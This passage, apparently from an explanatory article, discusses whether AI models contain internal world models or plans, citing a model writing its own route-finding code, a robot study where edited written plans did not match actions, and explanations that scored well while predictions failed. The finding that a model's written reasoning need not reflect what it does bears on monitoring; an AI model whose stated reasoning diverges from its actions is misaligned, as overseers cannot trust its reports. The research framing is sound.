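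GPT-6 Astra has built such a system for itself. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, added the rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

The argument against this is that the program shows little about the network that wrote it. A network can turn WALL IS PASS into a line of code by translating the sentence, without being able to predict where any move would lead. When choosing moves directly, the untuned version of Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter network solved only 2.2% of the levels with contradictory rules. The taxi-route transformers, by contrast, had no program to use, so any map they used had to be inside the network.

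The better answer depends on why someone is asking. To predict whether a deployed system will cope with the next change, it makes sense to count everything the system consults. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with whether training has produced a search inside the network, and a search program that engineers attached from outside is no evidence on that question.

Written reasoning is harder to judge than code, because nothing forces the network to act on it. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studies a robot model that writes a plan before it moves. The researchers told the robot which arm to use, but edited the network's internal activity so that the plan named the other arm. In the 17 runs where the edit worked and the robot would normally have reached for the object, it never used the arm named in the altered plan. It used the arm it had been told to use in 8 runs and stopped in the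 other 9.

A good written explanation can also accompany bad predictions. On the recent altered laws in SciGame, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored 0.815 out of 1 when it chose its own experiments, but its formulas predicted new measurements within the permitted error in only 5.6% of runs. (GPT-6 Astra graded the explanations, and gave credit for partial understanding and appropriate caution.)

By contrast, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly doubled at one setting when the system preserved its hidden reasoning, so something in that reasoning was useful for choosing actions. The useful part could have been a model of the game, a plan or just a record of what had already failed.

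An experimenter can test whether an agent uses a written rule by changing the rule. If an agent in the reversed corridor has noted that the buttons are swapped, the experimenter can copy the note into fresh episodes, leave out the record of earlier presses, and change half the copies to state that the buttons work normally. If the agent's first press follows whichever version it was given, it is using the note. To test for planning too, the experimenter would need a larger maze, where changing the note changes the best route and the agent can't succeed just by exchanging one button for the other.
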